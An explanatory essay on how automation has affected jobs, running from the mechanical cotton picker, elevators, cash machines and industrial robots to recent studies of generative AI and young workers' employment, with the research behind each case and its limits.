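### The cotton picker in the South

Cotton pickers had no comparable labour agreement. Federal law did not protect farmworkers' unions, and most Black Southerners could not vote until 1965. In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a mechanical cotton picker, which pulled cotton from the plants with wet, barbed, rotating spindles. By the late 1960s machines picked nearly the whole crop.

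Historians long described cotton pickers as workers displaced by machines. Peterson and Kislev (1986) used a statistical model of the harvest labour market to challenge this view, attributing 79% of the fall in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere and only 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Using a similar method, Holley's *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000) attributed 60% to higher wages and 40% to machines. *Second Emancipation*, a review on the Social History Portal, objected that the pay figures behind such estimates left out important costs of hand labour.

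In *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, Grove and Heinicke (2003) found that the pay for picking a given weight of cotton fell 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, twice as fast as the price of cotton. Pay should have risen if workers had left faster than farmers replaced them. They rebuilt the data for twelve states and allowed for falling cotton prices and government schemes to reduce planting, which earlier studies had ignored. In 1958, one such scheme took land out of cotton equal to 29% of the area planted in 1956. Grove and Heinicke estimate that the supply of pickers and the demand for them both fell, but that falling demand mattered more.

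The mechanical cotton picker and the planting schemes were both main causes of hand pickers leaving. Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the machine. Many migrants had never depended on the harvest, and many displaced pickers stayed where they were.

Black workers left the South in large numbers during the 1940s for war industries and to escape segregation, when machines still picked almost no cotton. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020) argues that planters in the Mississippi Delta organised to mechanise because this exodus had raised their labour costs. Mechanisation later helped to make the workers' departure permanent. The economic historian Gavin Wright therefore described the 1940s as a decade of "pull" and the 1950s as one of "push", which fits the evidence better than a single percentage for the whole period.

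The displacement of cotton workers does not stand out in national figures. The labour force was about 74 million in 1964, so half a million jobless cotton workers would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Many would not have counted as unemployed, because they had stopped looking for work or still had a few weeks of it a year. The commission wrote that too many of those who went north had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". The federal government subsidised the mechanisation of cotton farming, but proposals to retrain or relocate the workers failed.

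### Elevator operators

The economist James Bessen checked which of the roughly 270 occupations on the 1950 census list had since disappeared. Some had gone because demand fell, such as boarding-house keeping, and others because a new product replaced an old one, as the telephone replaced the telegraph. He found only one that automation had eliminated, the elevator operator.

An elevator operator used a lever to start and stop the car, lined it up with the floor and opened the doors. Push-button elevators had been on sale since the 1890s, but early models answered only one call at a time, so they mostly served private houses and small blocks of flats. Automatic levelling followed in the early twentieth century. Tall office buildings also needed someone to coordinate a bank of cars at rush hour, and automatic systems could not do this well until about 1950.

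Passengers were nervous about riding in elevators without operators, so manufacturers added emergency telephones and stop buttons. Strikes gave building owners a reason to overcome their tenants' doubts. In September 1945, New York's elevator operators and other building workers walked out for several days, and office workers could not reach their desks.

The census counted roughly 90,000 elevator operators in 1950 and fewer than half as many in 1970. By the 1980s they worked mainly in a few old or luxurious buildings. The occupation lasted for half a century after the first machine that could do its work, then mostly disappeared within thirty years. Building owners automated their elevators at different times, usually when they were ready to pay for new equipment, so a city's elevator operators did not all lose their jobs overnight the way telephone operators had.

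## Computers and industrial robots, 1970–2020

The computers that alarmed people in 1964 could do only what a programmer had spelled out step by step. Economists later based the standard account of how computers changed work on this limit. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Adding up a payroll is routine in this sense, even though many people find it hard. Most adults can drive through city traffic, but driving was not routine because nobody could write down the rules that a driver follows. The paper quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

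| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Fitting windscreens on an assembly line | Driving in traffic, cleaning a house |
| Mental work | Bookkeeping, connecting telephone calls | Managing people, preparing a legal case |

On this account, computers replace people in routine tasks and make people in non-routine mental work more productive. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases in minutes gives better advice. Computers should have little effect on the work of cleaners and drivers.

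### Testing the routine-task account

Autor and colleagues model output as (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computers, N is non-routine labour, and β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. R and C are added because a computer and a routine worker can do the same job, so no employer will pay the worker more than the computer costs.

Suppose β is a half and computers become 10% cheaper. Pay for routine work then falls 10%, and pay for non-routine work rises about 11%, because non-routine workers have more routine output to work with. Some people who can do both kinds of work switch to non-routine work. Total routine output rises, and computers supply all of the increase.

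To test this, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in which Labor Department examiners had rated the demands of more than 12,000 occupations. They ranked jobs on a scale with a 1960 average of 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average American job's score rose 11.5 points for managing and communicating and 6.8 for analysis, while it fell 8.7 for routine mental work and 4.3 for routine physical work. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common.

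Industries that relied most on routine work in 1960 tended to adopt computers fastest, although this explained only about a tenth of the differences in adoption between industries. Autor and colleagues calculated that the shift in tasks accounted for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations, as when a secretary stopped typing letters and began to organise meetings. The ratings behind these figures were crude. For example, finger dexterity was the measure of routine physical work, although surgeons need it too.

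### The thinning of middle-paid jobs

Routine tasks were most common in offices and factories, where typists, bookkeepers and machine operators earned middling wages. Most professional jobs and most low-paid jobs, such as cleaning, caring and serving food, were hard to reduce to rules. As computers spread, employment therefore grew at the top and bottom of the wage range and shrank in between, which economists call job polarisation. Sales, office, factory and machine-operating jobs made up about 60% of American employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012. Western European countries went through a similar change.

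Computers were not the only cause. Imports from China closed many American factories after 2000, and polarisation seems to have begun before computers were common. Schmidt and colleagues studied two centuries of patents and census occupations and traced it to the mid-twentieth century, possibly earlier, though it became stronger after 1980. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), technology explains roughly half of the shift from middle-skill jobs to low-skill services. Computers probably sped up a change that earlier machines had started.

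### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines took over one of the most routine tasks in a bank, counting out money. The United States had 60,000 of them in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife (2015), an economics website. Over the same years the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, attributed the increase to the falling cost of running a branch. An average city branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, so banks competing for customers opened 43% more branches in cities. The remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards and sorting out problems.

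This is the productivity effect, but it was weaker than people often suppose. If each branch had 35% fewer tellers and there were 43% more branches, the number of city tellers would have fallen by about 7%. The national rise must have come from outside the cities or from other years. The American population also grew by about a fifth between 1985 and 2002, so the number of tellers per person fell.

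Cash machines were only one reason banks opened new branches. Many states had restricted where banks could open them, but relaxed these rules in the 1980s. In 1994 Congress allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Without cash machines, banks would probably still have expanded, and they would have hired more tellers to do it.

The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2025). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* estimates that teller jobs have fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to just over 340,000. The 22% fall in branches would account for most of that decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the job losses to online and mobile banking, which let customers deposit a cheque without visiting a bank. The writer David Oks likewise argues that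 smartphones displaced tellers when cash machines had not. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, whereas banking apps gave customers less reason to visit them.

Economists and bloggers often cited bank tellers as proof that automation need not reduce employment. The example held for about forty years after the first American cash machine opened in 1969. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects teller jobs to fall another 13%, or 44,700, between 2025 and 2035. It also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or move on, so banks could make this cut by leaving about one vacancy in seven unfilled.

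### Robots in American towns

Industrial robots are easier to study than computers because they do fewer things. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it works without an operator, can be reprogrammed for new tasks, and can do several kinds of work, such as welding, painting and packing. Looms and elevators do not qualify. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and carmakers were the largest users.

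*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. Nobody had recorded how many robots each area had, so the paper estimated each area's exposure to robots from its local industries. For example, an area where a tenth of the workforce built cars scored high for exposure if carmakers nationally had added many robots per worker.

American firms might have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They also checked that the areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

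By 2007, robots had cut the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77% in an area with average exposure, compared with an area with none. About six jobs were lost for every robot, some of them in shops, building firms and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. The economists found no such losses from other computer equipment, which matches the Dutch evidence that workers lost earnings after their firms automated but not after the firms bought computers.

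When Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for benefits shared across the country, such as cheaper cars, their estimate of the loss fell to 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages for each additional robot per thousand workers. This national estimate depends on their assumptions about trade between areas, so it is less certain than the local one. It implies a total loss of perhaps 400,000 jobs over 14 years. American manufacturing lost more than three million jobs between 2000 and 2007, so robots can explain only a small part of its decline.

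### Robots in Germany

German employers installed far more robots than American employers did, about 4.6 per thousand workers in the average region between 1994 and 2014. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German local labour markets and found no effect on total employment. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two new jobs appeared in other industries, mostly in firms that sell services to businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security.

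Neither the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs nor the estimated gain in service jobs is quite statistically significant on the stricter of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report. Some of the service jobs may also be former factory jobs that were reclassified, since German manufacturers were outsourcing cleaning and security in the same period. The contractors generally paid less.

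German social security records let economists follow workers from job to job. Just over half of the manufacturing jobs lost to robots were ones that people starting work after 1994 would otherwise have taken. Most of those young people found work in services instead. In regions with more robots, they were more likely to go to university and less likely to take an apprenticeship. It is unclear whether they ended up worse off.

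Where there were more robots, workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at the same plant. About three-quarters of this increase came from people who moved to a different occupation within the plant, usually a better-paid one. Employers seem to have preferred retraining their staff to dismissing them. The minority who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it.

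### Why the two countries differ

Unions may explain part of the difference between Germany and the United States. Dauth and colleagues found that the loss of manufacturing jobs was about three times as large in German regions with fewer union members, where robots were also half as likely to lead plants to keep workers on. But the two groups of regions could differ in other ways, and the estimates for each are imprecise. German works councils, through which staff have a say in how a plant is run, can also negotiate alternatives to mass layoffs.

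Job protection explains who lost work better than it explains total employment. A union can persuade a carmaker to retrain its welders, but it cannot create jobs at a software firm. Those jobs depended on growth in German industry. Most of the gain in service jobs was associated with robots in car factories, whose owners exported much of their output. A carmaker that cuts its costs and sells more cars abroad needs more designers, programmers and cleaners at home. American carmakers had no comparable export boom, so the towns where they installed robots gained fewer new jobs to offset the losses.

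### Following individual workers

Robots account for less than 0.3% of American spending on equipment, so they cannot represent new technology in general. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, studied a much wider range of inventions. They used a language model to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine, and measured how closely important new patents matched each kind. They called an invention "labor-saving" for an occupation if it resembled the routine tasks and "labor-augmenting" if it resembled the non-routine ones. They then used social security records to follow individual Americans' earnings from 1978 to 2016, even when people changed jobs.

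Workers with high exposure to labour-saving inventions earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than similar workers with middling exposure. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. Both office and factory workers lost earnings, and age and education made little difference. More than half of the average loss came from workers who moved to another employer and took a large cut in income, most of whom had probably lost their jobs. Average pay in the affected occupations fell by only about 0.4% over five years, because that average leaves out workers who have left.

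Inventions that helped people with non-routine tasks raised total pay in the exposed occupations by 9.1% over ten years, almost entirely because employers hired more people. But people already doing the work earned 1% to 1.7% less over five years, and older and better-paid workers lost the most. Newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar established workers had. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the new tools required new skills, which made long experience with the old ones less valuable. The evidence for the newcomers' gain is weaker, because the sample was small and people tend to join an occupation when it suits them.

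In Germany the change mostly affected young people, while in the United States established workers lost out even when their occupation was growing. German workers were harder to dismiss, which may explain the difference, but the German study covers robots and the American one covers inventions of every kind. American workers in the same industries but outside the exposed occupations gained, which is consistent with cheaper production creating more work.

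### New kinds of work

If machines took over so many tasks, new tasks must have appeared to keep people employed. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured this reinstatement effect using an index of job titles that the US Census Bureau has kept for decades. Census clerks look up the jobs people report in the index and add unfamiliar titles to the next edition. The researchers compared successive editions, removed mere rewordings, and dated each remaining new title to the census in which it first appeared. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010.

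"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980 most new work was in factories and offices, in the middle of the pay range. Since 1980 most of it has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller amount in low-paid services. New work therefore largely stopped replacing middle-paid jobs around 1980, just as computers began to remove them faster.

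The economists also matched patents to jobs, using methods developed by Kogan and colleagues. New job titles tended to appear in occupations whose services inventions had made more useful, and to appear more slowly where inventions had automated the occupation's tasks. Automation reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, and the demand added by other inventions did not grow to match.

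The 60% figure is an estimate, because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. A title can also enter the index long after people start doing the job. "Sommelier" appeared only in 2010, though restaurants had employed wine waiters long before that. Some new titles owed more to rising incomes or an ageing population than to any invention. A worker who lost an assembly-line job in 1985 rarely got one of the new professional jobs.

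### Wapping, 1986

Computers also ended the bargain that printers had made over the Linotype. Linotype operators retyped what journalists had already typed, but by the 1970s a computer could turn a journalist's typing directly into a page. In 1974 the New York printers' union agreed to let the city's newspapers automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for its existing members, much as the West Coast dockworkers had protected their existing members.

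London's print unions would not accept computers on their employers' terms. *The Times* tried to force the change by stopping publication for almost a year in 1978 and 1979, but failed. Rupert Murdoch's News International bought the paper in 1981 and also owned the *Sun*, the *Sunday Times* and the *News of the World*. It equipped a new printing plant at Wapping in east London, supposedly for a new evening paper, and the electricians' union helped it recruit staff to run the plant.

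On 24 January 1986, after talks failed, about 5,500 print workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and produced all four papers at Wapping that weekend. A few weeks earlier, its solicitors had advised that dismissing workers during a strike would be the cheapest way to get rid of them, because strikers could not normally claim compensation.

The strikers picketed the plant for just over a year, and police arrested more than a thousand people. The company sent the papers out by lorry because it expected railway workers to refuse them. When one of the unions, SOGAT, asked its members at wholesalers not to handle the papers, a court seized its funds. Laws passed since 1980 had made such sympathy action illegal. The unions gave up in February 1987 and accepted payments for their members but no jobs. By the end of the decade the other national newspapers had also moved away from Fleet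 Street, the old centre of the trade, and adopted similar methods.

For most of the dispute, the unions demanded jobs at the new plant. Like American printers in 1889, they were fighting over who would run the machines. Linotypes had needed skilled operators, but by 1986 journalists could do the typesetting themselves. Newspapers could be published without compositors, so a strike by compositors put little pressure on their employer.

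### Robots and voting

Many workers who lost out to robots had no union strong enough to fight for them, and some political economists have looked for their resistance in elections. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that American areas with more robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016, after allowing for imports, immigration and the decline of manufacturing. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election.

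That calculation is less striking than it sounds because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined. Almost anything that moved a small share of voters could have changed the result.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because robots might already have pushed some people out of factory jobs, they measured exposure by the work each person would probably have done before robots spread, estimated from age, sex, education and region. People with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigration and tradition.

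Established parties probably lost some votes because of robots, but this may not count as resistance to machines. Trump and the European radical right campaigned mostly against immigration and, in Trump's case, foreign trade. Hardly any of them proposed to restrict robots, whereas the croppers of 1812 wanted to get rid of a specific machine.

### The 47% estimate

Frey was already well known for a 2013 paper with the engineer Michael Osborne, in which they estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2003 Autor and colleagues had given driving in traffic and reading handwriting as examples of what computers could not do. By 2013 programs that learned from examples could read handwriting and steer a car, so Frey and Osborne wanted to know how much further computers might go.

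For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged by hand whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They used these judgements to train a program that estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The program based its estimates on how much each occupation required nine abilities that Frey and Osborne expected to remain difficult for machines, including dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

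Frey and Osborne estimated the share of jobs exposed to automation. They wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps" within a decade or two, and did not predict how many employers would replace workers. Newspapers often reported the estimate as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo objected that such estimates leave out how other occupations and industries respond, and so cannot show what happens to overall employment.

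Treating each occupation as a single unit also raised the estimate of jobs at risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the calculation using a survey of what individual workers did. Many people in occupations classed as high-risk spent part of their time on things that machines could not do, such as dealing with customers, and the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

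American employment kept growing, from about 145 million jobs in 2012 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau expects another 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. These totals refute the newspaper version of the estimate, but they are a poor test of the original, since high-risk occupations could shrink while others grew.

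The predictions for individual occupations are a better test, and the results are mixed. Frey and Osborne gave tellers a 98% chance of automation, and nearly a third of teller jobs have gone. They gave accountants 94% and heavy lorry drivers 79%, but the United States now has more of both than in 2013. They gave writers 4% and graphic designers 8%, because they expected originality to be among the last things a computer could manage. By the end of 2022, anybody with an internet connection could use a computer to generate an essay or a picture in seconds.

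## Jobs since the arrival of generative AI, 2022–2026

Most studies of generative AI's effect on jobs start from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first version wrote fluent text that people had to check closely. Developers have since built agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

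### How well models do ordinary work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks that involve text, taken from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each kind of work scored the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without changes, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, models scored at least 7 on 60% of the tasks, at least 8 on half of them, and 9 on 27%.

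Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether workers would have any warning before AI became competent at their jobs. They found that progress looked more like a rising tide than a "crashing wave", their term for AI going from useless to competent at a job within a short time. Earlier tests, mostly on software, had suggested a crashing wave, because models succeeded at short tasks and failed at nearly all longer ones, with each new model able to do longer tasks than the last. In the new study, the success rate was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, and newer models did better on short and long tasks alike. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% by autumn 2025.

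Gradual progress gives workers and governments more time to adapt, but broad progress leaves workers with fewer tasks to move into. People in some of the occupations that Schmidt and colleagues studied had moved into other tasks.

The success rates of 60% or 70% do not apply to all work, because the researchers left out purely physical tasks and any that a language model seemed unlikely to speed up. An employer also needs somebody to find the three answers in ten that are not good enough, and checking can take almost as long as doing the work. This helps explain why employers use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced "observed exposure", a measure that counts a task only if people already use AI for it at work and gives more weight to uses that automate it. Theoretical exposure covers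 a much wider range of tasks.

### Unemployment, layoffs and the mix of occupations

American unemployment was about 3.6% when ChatGPT appeared and 4.0% in November 2026. According to *A weakening labor market* (Gould), employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the government lowered its job figures for September by 57,000 and for October by 21,000. PBS News (2026) had put October's gain at 165,000 before the revision. Hiring has clearly weakened, but one poor month is not enough to identify the cause.

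Few employers blame AI when they dismiss people. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons American companies give for job cuts. According to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*, companies attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025 and 208,227 to economic conditions. The AI total was tiny compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

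Companies' explanations for job cuts are poor evidence of whether AI caused them. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing", because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Another may prefer not to mention AI's role. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in a few months from October 2025, during a push into AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy.

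The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations. Its researchers calculate how far each occupation's share of employment has changed since November 2022, add up the changes and halve the total. If clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17% and nurses rise from 10% to 13%, the index is three points, meaning 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers expected large-scale automation to leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk.

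In its first analysis, in October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of jobs had changed by only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) adds that the faster change had begun before AI came into wide use. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in its latest update, on 14 October 2026, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

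### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of harm comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. They kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and tracked the number of employees of each age in each group.

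Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed groups had kept pace with the others, it would have been 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. This 19% shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew about 10%.

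This gap came from reduced hiring of young people, not from dismissals. Since 2022 fewer workers of all ages have left their jobs, and departures among young workers have fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. As in English bootmaking, the loss fell mainly on people who would have entered these occupations. These findings agree with Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé data on firms that adopted AI.

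Pay hardly changed. Base salaries followed much the same path in exposed and unexposed jobs, and starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. The records exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they may miss some loss of pay. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, and in a weak job market they may hire fewer people at the usual salary instead.

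Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a more specific sign of AI's involvement in records of how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies each conversation by whether the user hands a task over or works through it with the model. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where a larger share of use consisted of handing over tasks. A one standard deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between occupations, was associated with about 10% less growth among workers aged 22 to 25. There was no such pattern for collaborative use, which was associated with about 2% more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

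The economists suggest that AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, which is also what colleges teach. Experienced workers rely more on what they have learned on the job, and employment of older workers did grow faster in occupations that depend on experience. The evidence for young workers is weaker. Their employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for how many graduates each occupation employed.

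### Could something else explain the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline, which has other possible causes. American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change to tax law in 2022 made it more expensive to employ software developers. Employers who had learned to manage staff remotely may have become less willing to train beginners, or may have hired people abroad instead.

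The economists tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. Without any adjustment, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
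| How often employers offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction suffers most when borrowing becomes expensive, but AI has little effect on it. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and may understate how much the latest rise hurt office employers. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the gap, and leaving out technology firms changed it only slightly, so neither excess hiring in that industry nor the tax change can be the main cause.

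Offshoring is harder to test directly. But bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks mostly have to work on the premises, so an employer cannot easily move their jobs abroad. Among these occupations, too, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI.

Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap. In a second set of firms, with records only from 2021, the same adjustment leaves a gap of about six points, which could be due to chance. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the adjusted figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the kind of work that new graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Evidence from occupations with few graduates supports the second explanation, because young people there also lost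 ground if their work was exposed to AI. The true figure probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

During the pandemic, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, many of which they could do from home, rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, compared with 2018 and 2019. It then fell by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its earlier level. If employers had only been correcting their excess hiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment returned to that level. It continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling.

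According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI could still have prolonged the decline.

The most serious doubt arises because ADP's customers are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. At ADP's customers, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Another economist did find a similar pattern by age and industry in government payroll data. Young people have very likely lost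 some ground in exposed jobs, but 19% may be too high for the country as a whole.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that there were about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs overall than the 2005–2019 growth trend implied (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Extending that trend to 2026 gave about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number was about 31.9 million.

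White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That fall makes up slightly less than half of the 1.5 million shortfall. The rest are jobs that would exist if white-collar employment had grown as it did before the pandemic, and nobody can be sure that it would have. The researchers believe that employers mostly cut hiring rather than laying people off, which fits the payroll data on young workers.

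They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The dates suggest that AI did not start the decline. Employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT appeared, and in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms were using AI to produce anything. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, which continued as more firms adopted it and after the correction to pandemic hiring should have ended. Offshoring would produce much the same figures, because an employer who recruits abroad also stops hiring at home without dismissing anyone.

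One comparison in the report bears more directly on AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom affected every industry, although not equally, so they do not easily explain why the share fell mainly in industries that use AI widely.

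### Why the studies disagree

The strongest evidence that AI has had no effect on existing workers comes from Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. The study covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). According to Esposito and Zhang's summary, earnings and hours had not changed two years after workers adopted AI, and the estimates ruled out any effect larger than 2%.

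Chatbots had saved the Danish workers only about 3% of their time, so a large effect on pay would have been surprising. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Most importantly, the study followed people who already had jobs, and experienced Americans in exposed occupations had not fared worse either. The Danish results therefore conflict with the claim that AI has harmed workers in general, but not with the claim that it has made it harder for beginners to find work.

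*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) seems to contradict that narrower claim. It uses the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

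Recent graduates' unemployment was already high. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*, it has passed 5% and now exceeds the rate for the whole workforce for the first time in over thirty years. But unemployment is a poor measure of whether beginners can get into a profession, because a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. The young American women who became waitresses instead of telephone operators would have counted as employed too. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

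The group's small size also explains why national figures can show little change. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A gap of 21 percentage points in that group's job growth equals little more than 1% of all jobs. Even if all those jobs had moved to other occupations, the Yale index would have risen by only about one point. The Yale researchers' finding that the mix of occupations has changed little and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings about young workers could therefore both be correct.

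Small samples cause further disagreement. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose work Brookings also describes, used the household survey and found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. The survey reaches at most a few thousand employed people aged 22 to 25 each month, spread over hundreds of occupations. It can detect a general crisis, but it would probably miss a 10% or 20% fall in employment among young software developers.

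Other findings do conflict. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses online professional profiles, repeated the ADP comparison on its own data. By August 2026 it found a gap of 20% for the youngest workers, close to ADP's figure. But it also found a gap of 7% for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations, whereas experienced workers in the ADP data had no such gap. Another group of economists found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Profiles are less reliable than payrolls because people update them late or not at all. But the ADP sample includes only firms that stayed in business and remained ADP customers throughout, so it could miss some of the worst losses.

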